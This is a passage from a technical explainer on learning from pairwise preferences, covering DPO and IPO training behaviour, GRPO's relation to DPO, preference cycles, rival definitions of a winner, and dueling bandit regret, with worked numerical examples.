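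The reliance on scores causes trouble when one answer always wins. Bradley-Terry then requires an infinite gap between the two scores, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. A stronger penalty, meaning a larger $\beta$, slows this down but doesn't prevent it. To predict a 99% preference, $h$ has to reach 46 if $\beta$ is 0.1, 4.6 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.46 if $\beta$ is 10. The loss is still positive at 99%, so training keeps increasing $h$. The problem is common because most pairs in language-model data have only one label, so one answer wins every recorded comparison even where judges would split 60 to 40.

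A more general objective shows where the infinity comes from. The policy maximises the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus the KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is preferred to one from a fixed source and $\Psi$ is some function. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that DPO corresponds to $\Psi(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, the inverse of the logistic curve. This function increases more when a win rate rises from 99% to 99.9% than when it rises from 50% to 90%, and it goes to infinity as the win rate approaches 100%.

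Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the repair that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, uses $\Psi(p) = p$ instead. Its loss has a finite target, set by the penalty strength $\tau$:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left( h - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy. With $\beta = 1$ for DPO and $\tau = 0.25$ for IPO, unlimited comparisons lead to these policies:

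| How often A beats B | $h$ under DPO | A's probability under DPO | $h$ under IPO | A's probability under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 1.00 | 73% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 1.60 | 83% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 1.96 | 88% |
| 100% | no limit | 100% | 2.00 | 88% |

The IPO gaps are proportional to the straight-line link's gaps in the earlier table of link functions. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mentions a synthetic bandit experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

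A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss and still rank two answers in the wrong order. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, a target of 2 reduces this ratio only to 2.7. DPO has the same limitation when preferences are uncertain. With $\beta = 1$ and a 75% win rate for the preferred answer, the ratio falls only to 6.7. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, so even a perfectly trained policy may still give the rejected answer more often than the preferred one.

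### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO has the same weakness because both losses control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its starting value.

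In the worked update, the preferred answer could only gain, because each answer had its own adjustable number. A neural network uses the same parameters for many answers. Suppose the policy can adjust only how much it favours caveats, and the preferred answer contains one more caveat than the rejected one. An update that multiplies an answer's relative weight by $e$ for each caveat has this effect:

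| Answer | Caveats | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 30% | 9% |
| Rejected | 0 | 30% | 3% |
| Never compared | 3 | 40% | 88% |

With $\beta = 1$, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31, but most of the probability is now on an answer that no judge has seen.

The probability of a preferred answer can fall without this being a mistake. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, B beats C, but the best policy gives B a slightly lower probability than the reference policy does because A is better still. However, a fixed dataset may not show whether the answer that gains probability is any good. New comparisons of the current policy's answers would reveal this, as they did for the endless rallies in Pong.

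Another fix adds the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred answer, $-\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) mentions one such method, ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised training. The two losses can conflict. In the caveat example, the preference loss favours more caveats, but the imitation loss favours fewer, because the average answer has 1.5 and the preferred answer has 1. If both losses have equal weight, they cancel at the start and the policy doesn't move. The conflict should be milder in a large network, which has more ways to separate the answers.

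### Which answers to compare

The trained policy also depends on which answers the dataset contains. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this effect mainly for IPO, where the best policy has an exact formula. Let $\mu_j$ be the share of answer $j$ among the answers drawn for comparison. Then

$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, \exp\left( \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_j \mu_j\, P(i \succ j) \right)$$

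The sum is answer $i$'s average win rate against the answers in the dataset. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference policy that treats the three equally, two datasets from the same judges give different winners:

| Shares of A, B and C in the dataset | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Final probabilities of A, B and C |
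|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 57% | 62% | 37%, 60%, 3% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 56% | 50% | 62%, 35%, 3% |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B comes out ahead in the first dataset because it does so well against C. Chen and colleagues prove that no single choice of shares puts the Condorcet winner first for every preference matrix. For any matrix that has a Condorcet winner, however, some choice of shares puts it first, and their proof constructs one by including more of the answers that people prefer. Even so, some matrices have a consistent full order that IPO can't reproduce under any choice of shares.

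If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, IPO always ranks answers in the right order. But the dataset still affects how strongly the policy favours the best answer. Suppose answer A beats B 75% of the time, and A and B beat a poor answer, C, 99% and 97% of the time. If 80% of the sampled answers are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, the policy is about twice as likely to give A as B. If only 10% are C, it is almost ten times as likely. Comparisons with C barely distinguish A from B, so a dataset with fewer poor answers produces a more extreme and less varied policy.

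Unless preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly, DPO's ideal solution depends on the shares, for the same reason that the choice of pairs changes fitted scores.

### Training on the policy's own answers

Developers often repeat the process, each time collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and training on them. They may also use the new policy as the next reference. In Chen and colleagues' description, $\lambda$ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current policy, and $\alpha$ controls how closely the reference follows that policy, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (always the latest policy).

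Repeated rounds of IPO can nearly eliminate an answer that many judgments favour. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, both start equally likely, and $\tau = 0.1$. Each round sets A's log-odds to 1 plus $\alpha$ times their value after the previous round. With a fixed reference ($\alpha = 0$), A's probability stays at 73% after the first round. It settles at 88% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and at 99.995% if $\alpha$ is 0.9. If $\alpha$ is 1, B's probability approaches zero, although 40% of judgments favour it.

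With more answers, $\lambda$ also matters. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 60% of the time, and all the compared answers come from the current policy. With $\tau = 0.1$, the policy keeps oscillating around an equal mix if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.82. Taking half the compared answers from a fixed source raises this threshold to 0.96. A fixed reference, a stronger penalty and some older data therefore all help keep repeated training stable.

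Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, a public dataset of 35,331 scored answers. As predicted, higher settings led to stronger oscillation on 118 matrices with cycles and to nearly deterministic policies on 4,924 matrices with strong transitivity. These were calculations with four answers per prompt, so they don't show how fast a real language model would collapse. The researchers also decided each pair by a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, and this method itself creates cycles.

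### Groups of passes and failures

A computer can often check whether an answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right, which gives an absolute reward of pass or fail. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) calls a dominant method for training on automatically checked answers, uses this reward only to compare answers with each other. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ answers. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

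Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, work out what this means for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share $\hat p$ of the group passes, the average reward is $\hat p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}$. The advantages of a pass and a failure are therefore

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}}$$

Let $g_i = \nabla \ln \pi(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely, and let $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ be its averages over passes and failures. Leaving out the KL penalty, the adjustment for answer length and the limit on the size of each update, the gradient is

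$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_i A_i g_i = \hat p A^+ \bar g^+ + (1 - \hat p) A^- \bar g^- = \sqrt{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}\; \left( \bar g^+ - \bar g^- \right)$$

GRPO moves the policy towards the average passing answer and away from the average failing answer. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73, each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58, and the scale of the update is 0.43. The scale peaks at 0.5, when half the answers pass.

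If all answers in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the gradient is zero. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question that the policy first solves on its tenth attempt, so a group of eight attempts produces no gradient. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain only failures. GRPO discards the information that these answers are wrong, just as a list of winners and losers omits ties.

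*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to get a training signal from groups in which every answer fails. The model receives written feedback on the errors and tries again. If all the new attempts pass, the group still has no contrast, so the method pairs them with the earlier failures and trains on a loss similar to DPO's. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.3% on eight tests, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, though the feedback gave it information that GRPO did not have.

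### Whether GRPO amounts to DPO

The average direction for passing answers minus the average direction for failing answers equals the average difference over all pairs of one pass and one failure. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude that GRPO is "secretly" DPO applied to answers the policy has just written. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, state as a theorem that, for each pair, both methods push in the direction $g^+ - g^-$ and differ only in the positive weight they put on it.

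Gaikwad argues that GRPO and DPO are different objectives because they weight pairs differently. In GRPO, the weight on a pair depends on the rest of the group, whereas in DPO, other answers don't affect the loss on a pair. Gaikwad's example has four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the best two differ by 2.0 if they are the whole group, but by about 0.9 if the group includes all four. GRPO's weights also vary when rewards are pass-or-fail. In a group of eight, the weight on each pair of a passing and a failing answer is 0.031 if four answers pass and 0.047 if only one does.

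GRPO and DPO can agree on which answer is better in every pair and still move the policy in different directions, because they give prompts different positive weights. Suppose two prompts pull one parameter in opposite directions. A prompt where four of eight answers pass pulls it up with a force of 1, and a prompt where one of eight passes pulls it down with a force of 1.2. GRPO multiplies these forces by 0.50 and 0.33, so the parameter rises. DPO with one pair per prompt starts with equal weights, so the parameter falls.

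The weights also change differently during training: DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns it, while GRPO's depends on how many answers currently pass. Because a correct solution always beats an incorrect one, DPO's built-in penalty fails to hold the policy near the reference on pass-or-fail pairs. A developer may want to push the probability of wrong answers towards zero here, but the penalty no longer determines where training stops.

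### Two answers instead of sixteen

Wu and colleagues argue that a group in GRPO mainly supplies contrasts between answers. A pass and a failure on the same prompt come from the same model and tend to have correlated gradients, so subtracting one gradient from the other can cancel some of the noise. They tested this view by shrinking the group to two answers, which should work badly if GRPO needs a large group to estimate the average reward accurately. With two answers, the policy learns only when one passes and the other fails, and the advantages are then 1 and −1.

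They trained three small language models on mathematics problems, with the same prompts for both group sizes. Averaging the accuracies they report over five tests gives:

| Model and training data | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
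| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. That 98.1% includes performance that was there before training. Groups of two kept about 94% of the improvement shown in the table, which is still a good result with an eighth of the answers.

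The largest loss was on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. With 32 attempts per problem, DS-1.5B solved 46.8% of them after training with groups of two and 56.4% after training with groups of sixteen. Wu and colleagues argue that small groups needn't explore less, because eight rounds of two answers are at least as likely to include a success as one round of sixteen, provided the policy doesn't get worse between rounds. That argument assumes the same total number of answers, but in this experiment training with groups of two used far fewer. In a longer run, a version of the two-answer method that replaced pairs without a contrast did better than groups of sixteen in less time.

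The experiment is good evidence that large groups are often wasteful, but weaker evidence that GRPO is DPO. If the true success rate on a prompt is $p$, two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average update is $p(1-p)(\bar g^+ - \bar g^-)$. This is the gradient of the success rate, which ordinary reinforcement learning also follows, so we would expect the method to work regardless of any connection to DPO. Very large groups replace $p(1-p)$ with its square root, which gives hard prompts more influence. A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time then has a fifth of the weight of one that it solves half the time, instead of a twenty-fifth.

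Results from Truong and colleagues also suggest that the differences matter in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions over several steps with tools such as web search:

| Training method | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole attempts | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| GRPO adapted to several steps | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
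| DPO on whole attempts and matched steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, with more weight on hard pairs | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Plain DPO did worse than GRPO on all four tests, although Truong and colleagues present the two as equivalent apart from weighting. Outdated data are an unlikely cause, because their method builds its pairs from the current policy's attempts. But it keeps only the best and worst of four attempts, and ranks them partly by how few steps and tool calls each used. The gains in the last two rows came from comparing similar steps in a successful and a failed attempt, and from reweighting the pairs.

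## When preferences form cycles

Most of the methods described so far assume that every option has a score. No scores can fit a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. In that case it isn't obvious which option a learner should look for, and several reasonable definitions of "best" lead to different options from the same comparisons.

### How cycles arise

Suppose a judge ranks three answers by accuracy, clarity and brevity:

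| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | A | B | C |
| **Clarity** | B | C | A |
| **Brevity** | C | A | B |

The judge prefers whichever answer does better on two of the three criteria. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These preferences form a cycle even though the judge has made no mistakes and would choose the same way tomorrow. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with a robot's position, speed and stability. They credit the observation to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May.

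The rows could also be three people, each with a consistent ranking, but majority votes would still produce the same cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) recount in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that Ramon Llull made the same observation in the thirteenth century, in writings on church elections.

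### How often cycles occur

Cycles in recorded comparisons don't prove that the underlying preferences are cyclic. A judge who flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. The three options in the first section's matrix have a consistent order, but their margins are so small that one comparison of each pair would give a cycle 25% of the time.

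Recent measurements mostly concern language models that act as judges. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four models to compare summaries from SummEval, a public dataset with human ratings. They used 30 documents with eight summaries each, and asked about every pair three times. For coherence, the results were:

| Judge | Triples that form a cycle | Documents with at least one cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
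|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% |

Gupta and Kumar emphasise the second column of figures, but eight summaries form 56 triples, so a document has many chances to contain a cycle. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one cycle, which is close to Llama's figure. Mistral's cycles are concentrated in fewer documents than random placement would predict, which is about 90%. In its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples are cyclic, while coin flips would produce an average of 14.

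That looks more like a judge with no clear preference than one with a firm cyclic preference. Llama's fluency judgments also fit this reading. They formed a cycle in 67% of documents, and nearly all the summaries in the dataset are fluent, so Llama had to choose between near-equals. Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few results as possible, but this didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

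In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found higher rates for long answers to open-ended questions, with cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. They left out triples where two results already ruled out a cycle, so these rates aren't comparable with the ones above. They also didn't test whether noise could explain the cycles.

In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues had three small language models decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. They measured cycles with the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 if no triple is cyclic and 0 if as many as possible are. As the number of cases grew, the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same, whereas it would shrink quickly in a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores. But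 they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from one set of comparisons, and the expected share of cyclic triples in a random subset is the same at every size, whatever caused the cycles.

Among the models compared, Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next on all four datasets, yet Qwen was the least consistent within a run on three of them. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations of a single noisy ranking, the two measures rose and fell together. A judge that repeats the same cyclic choices in every run could have high agreement between runs but low consistency within each run.

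### Testing for more than noise

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one noisy ranking could explain a model's choices. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in pairs in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They gave each model every pair several times, in both orders and with four prompts.

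The test works as follows:

1. Compute each item's average win rate against the others.
2. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' averages into a preference probability. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from that curve, with as many comparisons as the real one.
4. Check whether the real data violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated data do.

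The real violations were larger in nearly every combination of model and task. This held at the 5% significance level or better when the researchers tested each prompt and order separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The smallest excesses deserve some caution because gaps in average win rates only approximate gaps in hidden scores.

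The test rejects a single score, but it doesn't measure how often preferences form cycles. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%, strong transitivity fails even though the order is clearly A, B, C. Some violations were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent rankings, as a group of voters does. In most cases, a Bradley-Terry model with up to five rankings predicted unseen pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking. But mixing can't be the whole explanation, because for Gemma 4 31B the fit produced only one ranking in three of the four tasks, even though the test had detected excess violations in all four.

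Some violations are plainly errors, such as those in comparisons of city populations, which have a true order. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between ranking Denver third and 41st among the 50 cities, while Denver is actually the 19th largest city in the US.

There is less evidence about people. Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to human votes on the same moral dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives. These figures don't imply a cycle, because if the voters made no errors, the 59% would win every pair and the majority's ranking would be consistent. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but report cycle rates only for the models.

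Search data provide indirect evidence about how common cycles are. Nearly all random sets of the search rankers discussed earlier had a Condorcet winner, but Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found none in the matrix they built from Microsoft's MSLR-WEB10k dataset. Cycles seem common enough that a learner with many options should be able to handle them, but raw cycle rates overstate how often a stable preference is cyclic.

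### Four kinds of winner

The following matrix contains a cycle:

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| **C** | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Pooling people with consistent rankings can't produce this matrix. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the percentages of judges who agree with each statement could add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 220, so at least a fifth of the judges would need cyclic preferences of their own, perhaps because they weigh several criteria.

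There is no Condorcet winner here, because each option loses to one of the others.

A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of other options. Each option here beats exactly one other, so all three tie. The Copeland result does not depend on margins, so A beating B 90% of the time counts no more than B beating C 60% of the time.

The Borda winner is the option most likely to beat a randomly drawn opponent. Here it is A, which loses to C but does very well against B.

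The von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues introduced it in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) by treating the preference matrix as a game in which two players each pick an option and the preferred option wins. The game is symmetric, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some mixture wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

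For a cycle of three options, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins over one half are 0.4 for A against B, 0.1 for B against C and 0.2 for C against A. A therefore gets 1/7 of the weight, B gets 2/7 and C gets 4/7. Against A, this mixture wins

$$\tfrac17 \times 0.5 + \tfrac27 \times 0.1 + \tfrac47 \times 0.7 = 0.5$$

of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.5 against B and C. B gets more weight than A, despite having the lowest Borda score, because B is the only option that beats C.

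Now suppose someone adds an exact copy of C, which ties with C and has the same results against A and B. No preference has changed, but two of the winners do:

| Rule | Winner with A, B and C | Winner after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | none | none |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | B |
| Borda | A | C, tied with its copy |
| Von Neumann | 1/7 A, 2/7 B, 4/7 C | the same, with 4/7 split between C and its copy |

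B becomes the Copeland winner because it now beats two options. In the Borda ranking, A falls to 0.50 because it is now compared with its worst opponent twice, while B rises to 0.43 and C falls only to 0.53. Dudík and colleagues consider this sensitivity to copies a serious weakness, because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically. The sensitivity also matters for language models, which often write nearly the same answer several times.

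### Why a Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda order

A Bradley-Terry fit also changes its favourite in this example. As explained earlier, maximum likelihood scores settle where each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, this means

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

Adding one half to both sides, for option $i$ against itself, gives

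$$\sum_{j} \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \tfrac12 + (K-1)\,b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the Borda score and $K$ is the number of options. The sum on the left now runs over all options, so it is the same function for every $i$, and it rises with $s_i$. The option with the higher fitted score must therefore have the higher Borda score.

For the three options above, the fitted scores are about 0.14 for A, −0.55 for B and 0 for C. They predict that A beats C 53% of the time, but A wins only 30%. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Adding the copy gives C the highest score.

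In their experiment, Gupta and Kumar compared every pair equally often. For each of the four judges, rankings by Bradley-Terry scores agreed with human rankings as well as rankings by simple win rates did.

### What each target costs to learn

With fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner, the regret of the best dueling bandit algorithms grows like $K \log T$ over $T$ rounds. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) achieves nearly the same growth for Copeland winners, even when no Condorcet winner exists.

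The first algorithm picks an option that could still have the most victories, then compares it with opponents likely to show that it doesn't. For $K$ options and $T$ comparisons, its regret grows like $K^2 + K \log T$. With 200 options, about the number of experiments that the search engine Bing ran at once, the $K^2$ term would remain the larger one even if $T$ equaled the age of the universe in nanoseconds. The second algorithm removes the $K^2$ term, giving regret of order $K \log K \log T$. It draws random opponents for an option and compares each pair until the better one is clear. This can waste comparisons on close pairs. If one option is preferred 50.1% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement of 1.8 million comparisons.

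A learner can estimate an option's Borda score by comparing the option with random opponents. Each result acts as a noisy reward for that option, so any ordinary bandit algorithm can find the Borda winner. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the preference matrix, no method can find it with substantially fewer comparisons. The number needed grows with the sum of $1/(b_1 - b_i)^2$ over all options except the best, where $b_i$ is the Borda score of option $i$ and $b_1$ is the highest.

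Borda learning accumulates a lot of regret when every comparison counts toward the total. In the example, A has a higher Borda score than C only because A does better against B. C looks better when the two are compared directly, so the learner has to keep showing people B, the worst option, to find out that A is the Borda winner. If the regret in a round is A's Borda score minus the average score of the two options shown, comparing A with B adds 0.125 and comparing C with B adds 0.15, however much the learner already knows about B.

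*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) shows that when the preference matrix can change arbitrarily from round to round, the best possible regret grows like $K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary bandits achieve about $\sqrt{T}$ under similar conditions. After a million rounds, ignoring $K$ and constants, the regret would be 10,000 for dueling bandits and 1,000 for ordinary bandits.

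A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the learner explores for $m$ rounds and loses a constant amount in each. Its estimates are then off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it may lose $T/\sqrt{m}$ over the remaining rounds. The total loss, $m + T/\sqrt{m}$, is smallest when $m$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can explore while losing less, because it loses little by trying a nearly optimal arm and learns how good that arm is.

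The von Neumann winner avoids this problem. Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks an option, and the copy whose option is preferred receives a reward of 1 while the other receives −1. The label is the payoff, so neither copy has to test options already known to be bad. Regret here measures how much better any fixed policy would have done against the options shown. It grows at most like $\sqrt{KT \ln N}$ for $N$ candidate policies, even if an adversary chooses the preferences.

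The computer has to store a weight for every policy, which is impossible when the set of policies is very large. Two other algorithms by Dudík and colleagues avoid this, but their regret grows like $T^{2/3}$.

| Target | Regret with fixed preferences | Regret with changing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | $K \log T$ | $\sqrt{KT}$, if the same option always wins |
| Copeland | $K^2 + K \log T$, or $K \log K \log T$ | – |
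| Borda | $K \log T / \Delta^2$ | $K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$ |
| Von Neumann | at most $\sqrt{KT \log K}$ | at most $\sqrt{KT \log K}$ |

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best Borda score and any other, and the table leaves out other gaps and some logarithmic factors. The rows measure regret against different targets, so a smaller entry doesn't make a target better. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives algorithms for the Condorcet and Borda targets that don't need to know in advance whether preferences will change. When preferences do change, the algorithms' regret bounds grow at the same $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$ rates.

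### Training a policy against itself

In the essay discussed in the first section, Christiano proposed training a system on comparisons between its own outputs. Each output is rewarded for beating the other, so training should lead towards the minimax solution of the game, which is the von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, this solution is to always choose it.

In the example, if a policy starts by producing A, B and C equally often, A wins 57% of the time against the policy's own outputs, C wins 53% and B wins 40%. Training therefore makes A more common and B rarer. As B disappears, A wins less often and C becomes the most common output, but then B starts to win again because it beats C. With simple updates, the policy can keep circling, while its average over all rounds approaches a mixture of 1/7 A, 2/7 B and 4/7 C.

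Self-Play Preference Optimization, which Colaço Carr and colleagues credit to Swamy and colleagues (2024), applies this idea to whole trajectories. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and the reward for each attempt is its win rate against the others. An equally good attempt can therefore get a lower reward later in training because the policy's other attempts have improved.

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues in 2024, applies it to language models. It trains a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent a cycle of preferences. The policy then learns to beat a mixture of itself and the reference policy, with a KL penalty that helps stop the circling. Colaço Carr and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 in which methods of this kind outperformed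 training on scores in tasks with few steps.

### Markov decision contests

Comparing whole attempts leaves the credit assignment problem discussed earlier unsolved, and that problem gets harder as tasks get longer. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid it by comparing single moments, where a moment is a situation together with the action taken in it. Their Markov decision contest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a preference margin $M$ in place of the reward. $M(u, v)$ is positive if moment $u$ is better than moment $v$, and it changes sign when the two swap places.

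Let $x_\pi(u)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on moment $u$ over an endless run. Policy $\pi$ is optimal if, against every rival policy $\rho$,

$$\sum_{u,\,v} x_\pi(u)\, x_\rho(v)\, M(u, v) \geq 0$$

On average, a random moment of the optimal policy's behaviour is at least as good as a random moment of any rival policy's. If the margin is the difference between two rewards, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. If there is only one situation, the optimal policy is a von Neumann winner among the actions.

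Colaço Carr and colleagues prove three main results for problems with finitely many situations and actions, where every fixed policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of situations. The first is that an optimal policy doesn't need a memory, because only the shares of time matter, and a policy that looks only at the current situation can match any shares that a policy with a full memory can achieve. An optimal policy may have to choose actions at random, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

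They also prove that a computer can find an optimal policy exactly in time that grows polynomially with the number of situations and actions. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has about $10^{60}$ fixed policies, which is too many to compare in a table. A linear program that uses shares of time instead has 501 variables and 901 constraints.

The third result concerns Hedged Policy Iteration, an algorithm for approximate solutions. In each round, it:

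1. measures how the current policy spends its time
2. rewards each action in each situation by its average margin against a random moment of that same policy's behaviour
3. estimates the long-run value $Q$ of each action under these rewards
4. multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, and rescales.

At the end, the algorithm returns a policy whose shares of time equal the average over all rounds, because the last policy may still be circling. After $k$ rounds, no rival beats the returned policy by an average margin of more than

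$$4\, M_{\max}\, \tau\, \sqrt{\frac{\ln |\mathcal{A}|}{k}}$$

where $M_{\max}$ is the largest possible margin, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\tau$ is larger if policies take longer to settle into their usual behaviour. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof also requires that the policies don't visit situations in a fixed rhythm.

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm with neural networks on 13 simulated control tasks of up to 2,048 steps, with ten runs each. They report that both learned significantly more efficiently than Self-Play Preference Optimization. They base this on the 12 tasks in which each version's confidence interval either exceeded the competitor's or overlapped with it. Because this count includes overlaps, it mainly shows that the new methods were rarely clearly worse.

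The experiments also provide little evidence about cycles. In 11 tasks, the margin was the difference between two rewards, so the preferences couldn't form a cycle. The other two tasks had cyclic preferences by design. In one, the best policy moves the tip of a robot arm in a circle, and in the other, a walking robot has to divide its time equally between three features of its movement. A program supplied all the margins, including their size, which people's comparisons don't reveal. The gains were similar in a further test that used preference models learned from recorded data.

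The theory's main restriction is that it compares moments without regard to their order. If one robot picks up a cup before pouring and another pours first, the theory can't represent a preference between them when both spend the same share of time on each action.

### The case for a fixed score

A von Neumann winner only guarantees that no rival beats it more than half the time. This guarantee matters if a competitor can choose its answer after seeing the policy, but often there is no such competitor and users just want a good answer. In the example, the mixture gives them B two times in seven, although they prefer A to B 90% of the time.

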